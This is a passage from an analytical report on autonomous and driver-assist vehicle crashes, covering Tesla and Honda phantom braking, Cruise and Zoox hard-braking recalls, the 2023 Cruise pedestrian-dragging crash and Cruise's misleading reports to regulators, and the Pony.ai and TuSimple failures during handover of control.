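The absence of collisions is less surprising once the closing distances are calculated. In the most severe of the typical events, the car loses 20 mph in one second. If it was travelling at 65 mph and the driver behind was going the same speed and does nothing, the gap shrinks by about 4.5 metres in the first second and by about 9 metres in each second after that.

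| Following distance at 65 mph | Time until contact if nobody reacts |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds (58 m) | About 7 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds (15 m) | About 2 seconds |

The danger depends heavily on who is behind the Tesla and how close they are. A driver following at the recommended two-second distance has ample time to brake, and the Tesla driver has time to press the accelerator, but a tailgater has little more time than a normal reaction takes.

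The danger of phantom braking depends partly on how much speed the car loses. On 24 November 2022, a Tesla Model S moved into the far-left lane of the San Francisco Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were injured, including a two-year-old child, according to The Intercept (2023), which obtained surveillance video of the crash. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving. McFarland reported in *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* that the car had slowed to 7 mph and that its driver-assistance software had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Those data do not establish whether the software braked the car or, if it did, which part of the software was responsible. NHTSA's finding of no collisions in PE22-002 covers only two models from two model years. The Model S was not one of those models, so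 the crash does not contradict the finding.

Complaints about Honda's AEB include many more alleged crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) on the Honda Accord and CR-V listed 278 complaints and six alleged crashes among 1.7 million vehicles. By April 2024 NHTSA had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to false activations, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the step before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 consumer complaints. The complaint figure is probably the total from all sources, because NHTSA itself had received 1,294. In January 2025 the agency opened a similar analysis of two other Honda models, the Insight and Passport, for which its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 475 reports and three alleged crashes.

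At the rate alleged for the Accord and CR-V, the 695,000 Teslas would have had about 11 crashes, so the Tesla fleet was large enough that some crashes would be expected. The comparison is rough, because the Hondas had been on the road for different lengths of time and nobody has confirmed that false braking caused their crashes. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system and its limits, but many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or told them it was normal. None of these documents identifies what triggered the brakes.

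### Cruise: a hard stop in the middle of a turn

The files on robotaxis are more detailed and include confirmed collisions. On 3 June 2022, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the stopped robotaxi. Reuters reported that the crash injured two people.

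Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an override causing harm because of a mistaken prediction. The software braked for a speeding car that really was approaching, so this was not phantom braking in the usual sense. But the collision it predicted did not happen, and braking left the robotaxi stopped in an intersection.

Cruise defended the manoeuvre in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), arguing that the system had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. It added that police considered the other driver most at fault. It also wrote that its next software release would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. That suggests a better option existed, although the evidence has the same weakness as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash.

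Cruise stressed that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. A single crash gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be as high as about one in 26,000 turns at 95% confidence. Cruise banned these turns and reduced the area in which its cars operated until the new release was ready in July.

Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it was filing in deference to NHTSA and for transparency, but NHTSA said the law required the filing (Euronews, 2022). According to NHTSA, the software could incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or react too little to a sudden change of direction.

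### Braking for someone behind

In December 2022 NHTSA opened a broader investigation of Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes three crashes in which a Cruise robotaxi with a safety driver on board braked hard in response to a road user approaching fast from behind, who then ran into it.

A car may brake for a vehicle behind it because its software expects that vehicle to pass and cut in ahead. For example, a car that predicts a motorcycle will swerve in front of it will slow down to make room. If the motorcycle stays behind, braking brings the two closer together and creates the conflict the car was trying to avoid. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists a wrong prediction of the follower's path as one of three possible causes. The others are reduced sensor precision when the follower is very close, and a mistaken response to a supposed risk ahead that is unrelated to the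 follower.

NHTSA closed the case in August 2024 after examining 7,632 hard-braking events. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024) on Cruise, these were braking commands that exceeded thresholds such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* called them "reports of hard braking", which makes them sound like complaints. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury. Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars.

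The risk of a crash per false activation can't be calculated because NHTSA did not publish how many of the 7,632 events were unnecessary. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760, but if only a tenth of the events were unnecessary and all ten crashes came from that tenth, the risk would be one in 76.

Zoox, another robotaxi developer, had two similar crashes within five days in April 2024. Both involved Toyota Highlander test cars with safety drivers, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) on the opening of the Zoox case describes the injuries as minor. Zoox gave NHTSA this account:

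- In Las Vegas on 24 April, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind.
- In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

The San Francisco car was travelling at 7 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a republished incident report. The safety driver took over before the motorcycle struck the car, but could do little because the car had already braked.

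NHTSA eventually found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Zoox links the closing of the case to a March 2025 recall of 258 vehicles. According to Claims Journal (2025), the first of the two faults was that the software could overreact to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the light had turned green. A hard stop at that point is risky because the traffic behind has started to move.

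Both companies disputed that they had a safety defect. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Zoox argued that the situations were rare and the consequences mild, and said that neither fault had occurred on its driverless robotaxis. Those points are relevant, but comparing frequencies leaves out how surprising the braking is. A driver following a human can often see the reason for a stop, such as a pedestrian stepping out. NHTSA told Zoox in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) that people behind its cars could not reasonably anticipate the braking. The road user who had triggered it was not ahead of the car.

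These files show that needless or excessive braking can injure people, though they record no deaths. They do not count the collisions that hard braking prevented, so they cannot show whether a system that brakes less readily would be safer overall. Regulators' tests for false activation, covered in a later section, address part of that gap.

### Fixed rule or learned prediction?

The documents identify the responsible component in very different degrees of detail:

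| Case | What braked | Cause given | Fixed rule or learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, 2021 | AEB | Chips lost communication, and neural networks reported false velocities | Learned component named, disturbed by a software fault |
| Tesla investigation, 2022–2026 | Cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | None established | Neither |
| Cruise crash, June 2022 | Reflexive planner | Wrong prediction of an oncoming car's path | Safety feature and prediction named, but not how either was built |
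| Cruise recall, 2024 | Driving software | Wrong prediction, reduced sensor precision or false risk ahead | Prediction named as one possibility, but not as learned |
| Zoox recall, March 2025 | Driving software | Excessive caution, or a wrongly anticipated collision | Neither |

It is an inference that Cruise's reflexive planner was hard-coded and its prediction model was learned. The planner behaves like a hard-coded override, and developers commonly train the models that predict other vehicles' paths. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". Cruise said its updates had improved perception, prediction and planning, which covers nearly everything between the sensors and the brakes. NHTSA had asked Zoox for the paths its software predicted in each incident and the software's confidence in them. That information could show whether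 a bad prediction or an overcautious rule was to blame, but the agency's closing summary does not include it.

Zoox was more specific about another crash, on 8 April 2025, in which one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the company blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could keep predicting with high confidence that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi would plan its path around that movement and respond too late to avoid a collision. Here too the software predicted a movement that never came, but the result was a late response instead of a needless stop. Making the robotaxis brake less readily would not have corrected that error. Zoox found that the error occurred only above 40 mph, and kept its driverless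 cars off faster roads until it had updated the software.

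## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: the pull-over after a collision

After a collision, a driverless car's software must either keep the car where it is or move it out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

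Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behavior. Both relied mainly on Cruise's own data, documents and staff, and the public version of Exponent's report has long redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines and judged the car's design more harshly than they did. Because his timeline is based on theirs, it does not independently confirm them.

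### How the software chose a response

Cruise called the component at fault the Collision Detection Subsystem. According to Cruise's recall report, it both detected a collision and selected what the car did next. It was therefore a monitor that also chose the fallback. Exponent describes its work in roughly these steps:

1. When the combined sensor data exceed a threshold, the subsystem registers a collision.
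2. It sorts whatever the car hit into two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a vehicle. Anything the software has not managed to classify goes into the second group.
3. It estimates whether the impact came at the front, the rear, the left or the right.
4. It ranks the severity by the likelihood of injury and assigns a stopping manoeuvre.

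In an emergency stop, the car brakes and stays where it is, whereas in an "outermost lane stop" it moves to the lane at the edge of the road before stopping.

Exponent says Cruise's prediction model used deep learning to forecast the movements of other road users, but does not say how Cruise built the post-collision logic. The groups, ranks and assigned manoeuvres look like a hard-coded override, but this is an inference because Exponent's redactions cover much of the detail.

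### The crash, second by second

Shortly before 9:30 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Market and 5th Streets. The robotaxi had no passengers. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

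| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | About 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | About 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
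| −0.25 | 19.1 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Not published | A wheel-speed check triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest |

The learned prediction model forecast that the woman would clear the robotaxi's lane before the car got there, and she did. Koopman objects that the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. He considers this inconsistent with California's vehicle code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to protect the pedestrian. Because the code allows actions other than slowing down, it is arguable whether the car breached it. Police cited the woman and the Nissan's driver, and found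 the Nissan's driver most at fault. A slower robotaxi would have been further back when the woman landed in front of it, whether or not the law required it to slow down.

About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan became consistent with a collision between them. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's own route and found no conflict. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, so it had no basis for predicting that anyone would be thrown sideways.

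After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi braked because the software detected occupied space ahead, without identifying what occupied it. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because such a check does not depend on a correct label. But the braking came late and slowed the car by only half a mile per hour before impact.

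### Whether the car could have stopped in time

The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking by then to avoid touching her. Koopman correctly concludes that physics did not rule out stopping in time, but a car that reacted only to her landing would have had no time to detect her and respond. Braking somewhat later would still have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

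There is a better argument for an earlier stop, which starts from the moment the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi was then travelling at 7.9 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 23 metres from the place where it later struck her. Suppose its software had taken half a second to respond, which uses up 4 metres:

> braking needed = 7.9² ÷ (2 × 19) ≈ 1.6 m/s²

A driver slowing for a traffic light often brakes harder than that. Exponent still wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. The published figures do not support this, although the redacted pages might. In a blog post accompanying the reports, Cruise left out the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor, but Fox Business reported that, according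 to Exponent, the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

Exponent's claim about human drivers is better supported. They typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, for a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds when only 2.9 were available. A computer can respond faster, and the robotaxi industry often gives this as a reason to expect safer driving. The robotaxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting a pedestrian in the next lane, but the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

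### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

The subsystem located an impact using the tracks of nearby objects from just before it. By then the woman was low and close to the bumper, where the lidar sensors could barely detect her. Koopman attributes this to the car's body blocking their view. The sensors could still detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact and selected the outermost lane stop instead of the emergency stop.

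Other information indicated a frontal impact. A quarter of a second before the impact, the software had braked for something directly ahead. Then the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian and set off the anti-lock brakes. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Nothing in the published account suggests that the subsystem used any of this to revise its choice.

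The rule therefore relied on the same object tracking that had already faltered before the crash, the weakness described earlier as shared perception. Cruise's engineers had guarded against one consequence by making the subsystem treat every unidentified object as a vulnerable road user. Exponent found that losing the "pedestrian" label therefore made no difference to the response, although losing her position did.

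That finding also reflects badly on the design, because the subsystem had treated the impact as a possible collision with a person and still selected a manoeuvre that moved the car. Even if the impact had been at the side, a person hit there can fall under the wheels, so the location of the impact does not establish where the person is two seconds later.

### The map error

The car should not have moved after a side impact either. It had stopped in the outermost lane, beside a bicycle lane behind flexible posts, so it already met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a place to stop.

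By Exponent's description, the car would probably have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct. Cruise acknowledged the map error as a contributing factor but "not a leading cause", and its recall report omits the map. Koopman responds that maps will always contain mistakes, so a car's behaviour after a crash has to be safe despite them.

### The wheel check that ended the manoeuvre

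The car took about seven seconds to cover the 20 feet. It reached 7.7 mph but averaged about 2 mph. Its traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other three wheels that the software put the car into a "degraded state".

Cruise handled vehicle faults with degraded states numbered one to five, each with a prescribed response. In state one, the car could finish its shift and go for service. In state three it pulled over, in state four it slowed gradually to a stop away from high-risk places such as intersections, and in state five it stopped quickly in its lane. This scheme also looks like a fixed rule, and here it overrode the pull-over that the first rule had started.

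The car might have dragged the woman much further than it did. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software would otherwise have kept it moving for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block, to find somewhere safe to stop.

The check responded to the car not moving properly, without identifying a trapped person as the cause. If the woman had been lying where she did not interfere with a wheel, the check might never have triggered. It also stopped the car slowly. Exponent calls the response an "immediate stop", but Koopman identifies it as the gradual kind, and the timing supports him. The car took three seconds to stop after the check triggered. It could have stopped from 7.7 mph in less than one second if it had braked as hard as it did after hitting her, at an average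 of 0.44 g.

### Remote staff and the case for waiting

Cruise employed contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona who could see and hear through a car's cameras and microphones. In Koopman's timeline, they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already moving to the side. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team had seen.

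Cruise later confirmed to California regulators that the car had started the pull-over on its own, and said that remote staff gave their first input after it had come to rest. Notes from a meeting on the morning after the crash seem to describe the pull-over as the designed response to what remote assistance had characterised as a minor collision. That is implausible, because the car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact.

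Koopman argues that the software should have required a human's approval before moving the car, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian, lost her and then hit something. "Before you move your car, you're going to find out where the pedestrian is," he told Michigan Public (2023), describing what most human drivers would do. Exponent, working for Cruise, similarly concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

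The wait would have been short, since the staff were connected within seconds. It is less certain that they would have made the right decision. Their video was slightly delayed, and a mobile connection can fail, in which case the car would have to stay stopped until someone arrived. Cruise also first rated the crash as minor. Koopman traces that rating to information from the remote staff, but neither report explains it. An operator who believed the collision was minor might have approved the pull-over. Human confirmation would therefore work better if the operator had to check the camera views along the sides of the car and answer a specific question, such as whether anyone could be underneath.

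### Why pull over at all

Cruise had a sound reason for moving cars after some collisions. A car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit by another vehicle or delay an ambulance. After two cars scrape each other, drivers are usually right to pull over before doing anything else. Cruise wrote that its software was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision.

Cruise had also drawn criticism for cars that stopped and did not move. In August 2023 a line of its robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the city complained that Cruise cars interfered with emergency crews. Koopman suggests this pressure may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. That is a reasonable guess, but he cites no internal document to support it.

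The choice depends on how likely it is that someone is under the car. Let p be that probability, H the harm done by moving the car with a person underneath, and W the harm to be expected from waiting in the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if:

> p × H < W

If H were a thousand times W, for example, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. The chance may well be that low after a scrape with another car, but this is very unlikely after the car has hit an object that its software treats as a person. Moving also had almost no benefit in this crash, because the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach.

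Koopman mainly criticizes the idea of a minimal risk condition, a term he calls "at best, a relative statement". Staying put and pulling over both end with a stopped car, so aiming for a minimal risk condition does not help an engineer choose between them. That goal also leaves out the harm a car can do while reaching that condition.

He proposes a stricter condition, under which a car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. A car whose sensors cannot see underneath it could then never move unaided after hitting something that might be a person. Some cars would block a lane after hitting a traffic cone or a rubbish bin. That seems acceptable if staff can clear most such cases remotely within a minute, but harder to justify if they have to send someone to the scene.

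### The recall and the odds of a repeat

Cruise filed a recall report on 2 November 2023, which became NHTSA recall 23E-086. It covered 950 units of the driverless software, every version with the subsystem produced between October 2021 and October 2023. The remedy was an update to the subsystem, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. Cruise did not describe what it had changed. The update might have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, or simply made the car stay put more often.

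That result, like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, covers only the event the engineers were trying to correct. Cruise installed the update on test cars with human supervisors and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming driverless service.

Cruise also estimated how often the fault could cause harm. After about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running simulations, it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise did not publish the method or assumptions behind this estimate.

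The fleet's mileage allows a rough check. Quinn Emanuel puts Cruise's total driving before the crash at more than five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% if they occur every 10 million miles, and about 5% if they occur every 100 million. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the range better, but a single event is weak evidence, and the estimate was made only because the crash happened.

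A rate this low is less reassuring for a fleet than for a single car. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. The rate is also too low for a company to discover the fault before launch by test driving alone.

Cruise did not have this estimate when it first decided whether to keep driving. The day after the crash, its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country on 26 October, the day it completed the estimate. At the illustrative mileage above, the chance of a repeat in the 24 days between the crash and the pause was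 between 2% and 20%.

NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, separate from its case on hard braking. It reviewed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Cruise cars had hit pedestrians five times, injuring three people, and had tried to avoid the collision each time. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The updated subsystem therefore has no published record in driverless service.

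### What Cruise told regulators

Koopman thinks Cruise's handling of the aftermath, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason it had to stop operating. On 3 October its staff briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted the video. A written report to NHTSA that afternoon also left out the dragging. The California DMV, whose order describes the full stop and the movement that followed, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits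 To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that defers prosecution. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024).

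## Pony.ai and TuSimple: switching the automated driver off and on

Two less serious crashes happened just after an automated driving system (ADS) switched off or on. In October 2021 a car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a median in Fremont, California, after a diagnostic check had shut down its ADS. In April 2022 a truck belonging to TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, swerved into a concrete barrier in Tucson, Arizona, when the people on board tried to switch its ADS back on. Neither crash injured anyone, and neither company blamed a mistake in detecting objects or predicting traffic.

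### A rounding error in Fremont

On the morning of 28 October 2021, the Pony.ai car, with nobody at the wheel, turned right onto Fremont Boulevard and began changing lanes to the left. It hit the centre divider and a traffic sign on it, damaging the car's front and underside. Pony.ai's description in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) gives no cause and does not mention a shutdown. The company explained the cause four months later in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

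The car's planning system checked for a "geolocation mismatch", a disagreement about where the car was. Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, which introduces tiny rounding errors. In standard computer arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test for whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Pony.ai's check treated a harmless discrepancy of this kind as a real mismatch and shut down the ADS. Programmers usually guard against this by setting a tolerance, so that a check ignores differences too small to matter. Pony.ai does not say whether its check had one.

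Pony.ai called the combination of circumstances behind this false activation "very rare" but gave no rate.

### What was left in control

The car hit the sign less than two and a half seconds after the shutdown. Pony.ai attributes the collision to "the vehicle's momentum" and mentions no fallback. In the NHTSA filing, the company does not give the car's speed or say whether the brakes came on or the wheels stayed turned. No safety driver could take over, because the car was in what NHTSA calls "driverless autonomous mode".

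An invented example shows why a shutdown during a lane change is dangerous. Suppose the car was travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), pointing 3 degrees away from the direction of the road, and coasted in a straight line for 2.5 seconds:

> distance = 13.4 × 2.5 ≈ 34 m
>
> sideways drift = 34 × sin 3° ≈ 1.8 m

That is about half the width of a lane. Moderate braking at 4 m/s² from the moment of the shutdown would have stopped the car in about 22 metres. Under these assumptions, even a fallback that only applied the brakes would have stopped it short of the sign.

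The check was therefore too sensitive, and it responded to a mismatch by shutting down the ADS, which left a moving car with nothing steering it. Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated all three affected vehicles the next day, but it reported no change to the shutdown response. Even a real mismatch would not have justified a shutdown, since a car that has lost its place on the map can usually still detect the lane and brake. If other checks could also shut down the ADS while the car was moving, correcting this one did not remove the danger.

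The California DMV suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing on 19 November 2021, TechCrunch reported. Pony.ai filed a recall after NHTSA told the company in February 2022 that its software had a safety defect.

### An old left turn in Tucson

On 6 April 2022, the TuSimple truck was travelling at 65 mph on a dry stretch of Interstate 10 with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. The ADS had disengaged a few minutes earlier. Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022) describes a leaked video in which a test driver reaches over to switch it on and the truck immediately jerks left. The truck crossed another lane and the shoulder, narrowly missing a pickup. The safety driver steered right, but the truck's left front corner hit the barrier, scuffing a tyre and damaging a radar unit.

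The best account of the cause is an internal TuSimple report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). Someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the ADS before engaging it, and the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a truck covers 2.7 miles in that time, so the command may have been meant for a place far behind it.

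According to the internal report, the system should have erased the command, but none of the published accounts explains why it did not. TuSimple told NHTSA that the computer had not been initialised and that an "uninitialized vehicle control unit rotated the steering to the left". Initialising a computer normally sets its memory to known starting values, so skipping that step could have left the last command in place. This inference does not explain why the software kept the command when the ADS disengaged or accepted it when the ADS came back on.

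### Human error and missing safeguards

TuSimple blamed the two people in the cab, saying in a statement of 26 July 2022, quoted by CDLLife, that they had "incorrectly reengaged" the ADS without completing all the necessary steps. Xiaodi Hou, then TuSimple's chief executive, took responsibility for the crash but attributed it to human error and called it an incident with a "correctable flaw", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

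Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that blaming the whole accident on human error was misleading, because common safeguards would have prevented it. They named three:

- A safety driver should be unable to engage an ADS that is not working properly.
- The truck should ignore commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old.
- The system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

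The engineers have the stronger case. A skipped step may well have triggered the crash, but people who restart a system many times will eventually skip a step, and one omission was enough here to send a truck across a motorway lane. TuSimple's remedy supports them, since it modified the software so that nobody can engage the ADS until the computer is fully functional. On an August 2022 earnings call, Hou said that the company had overhauled the interface so that human error "won't cause a machine error" and had tightened its training. TuSimple later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

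Koopman, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, wrote in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) that the driver had reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope. He compared the case to a "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. He also asked whether two people had to complete a checklist before engaging the system, and if so, why they had not followed it.

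Four months earlier, TuSimple's safety framework for driverless tests had described such a procedure, in which an operator made sure that all start-up checks had passed before giving the truck the final signal to engage (TuSimple, 2021). The framework covered only the driverless pilot, so the crew in Tucson may have worked under different rules. If their procedure was similar, it relied on a person for a check that software could have enforced.

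The safety driver may also have lacked a reliable way to take back control. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off the ADS, and that managers had dismissed their concerns. No published evidence shows that this fault contributed to the crash.

Hou defended the company's record by saying that this was the only incident it had been responsible for in 8.1 million miles of testing. But this type of fault can occur only when someone engages the system, and a truck might then drive for hours, so a rate per engagement would be more informative than a rate per mile. TuSimple did not publish the number of engagements.

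The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates US trucking companies, investigated and closed the case in March 2023 without a penalty. TuSimple (2023) said that NHTSA had not opened its own investigation.

### Was the ADS driving?

Crashes during a transfer are hard to classify. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS, including those in which the system was on shortly before impact. TuSimple reported the Tucson crash but argued that it did not have to, because the ADS had not been operating in the previous 30 seconds. According to Land Line, the company answered "Unknown, see Narrative" when asked whether the automation had been engaged. The Carnegie Mellon researchers said that the ADS had turned the wheel. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as the ADS, because the main driving software may have been inactive when the steering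 unit executed an old command from it.

In the Fremont case, the ADS had been off for up to two and a half seconds when the car hit the divider. Pony.ai filed four reports about that crash between 12 November and 15 December 2021, and NHTSA opened an audit of whether the reports were accurate and on time. A database that recorded only whether an ADS was on at the moment of impact would miss crashes that a shutdown caused.

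### Learned or hand-written?

None of the crash accounts attributes either failure to a learned component. According to *Our Technology*, a page on Pony.ai's website, the company began bringing reinforcement learning into its driving technology around 2020. The recalled software dates from 2021, so it may have included components trained this way, but the recall filing identifies none. Pony.ai corrected the faulty check by revising lines of code that handled rounding errors, so the check was almost certainly hand-written.

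TuSimple was more specific about its software in general. Its 2021 framework refers to the data used to train its perception algorithms, so those algorithms were learned. It also says that the modules for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control "rely heavily on various artificial intelligence techniques", but does not specify which techniques each module used. It is unknown whether a learned policy produced the old left-turn command, which may have been correct when the software issued it.

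### Three seconds at 65 mph

A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second. If a transfer of control takes three seconds, the truck travels:

> 29 × 3 = 87 m

That is almost the length of a football pitch, and whatever is controlling the truck has to keep it in its lane throughout. A truck 2.6 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre lane, has only about half a metre to spare on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², it would reach the lane line in about 0.7 seconds. A surprised driver may need longer than that just to begin correcting the steering.

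A fixed limit on steering could have helped in Tucson. For a vehicle with a wheelbase of 6 metres and a maximum sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² (both illustrative figures), the largest permitted angle of the front wheels is roughly:

> wheelbase × sideways acceleration ÷ speed² = 6 × 2 ÷ 29² ≈ 0.014 radians, or 0.8°

At 10 mph the same rule would permit more than 30°, enough for a tight turn at a junction. It would block a turn that sharp at motorway speed, whatever had produced the command. A wrong command could still be dangerous, because a truck turning as sharply as the rule allows leaves its lane in less than a second.

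### What a safe transfer has to check

The receiver has to be ready before the current controller gives up control. In Tucson, a human was driving safely until the ADS, which was not ready, took over the steering. A safer design would have kept the human in control until the ADS had passed its own tests and confirmed that it was receiving current data. The same rule applies when control passes from the ADS to a human. Uber's operator in Tempe was not ready to take over because she was not watching the road, and in Fremont there was no human driver to take over.

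The software must act only on recent commands. It can attach a time to each command, delete all pending commands when the ADS disengages, and reject any that are too old when it engages again. These measures overlap, which helps if one fails. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggested a limit of two hundredths of a second, which is strict but reasonable, since a truck at 65 mph moves about 0.6 metres in that time. TuSimple's command exceeded this limit by a factor of about 7,500.

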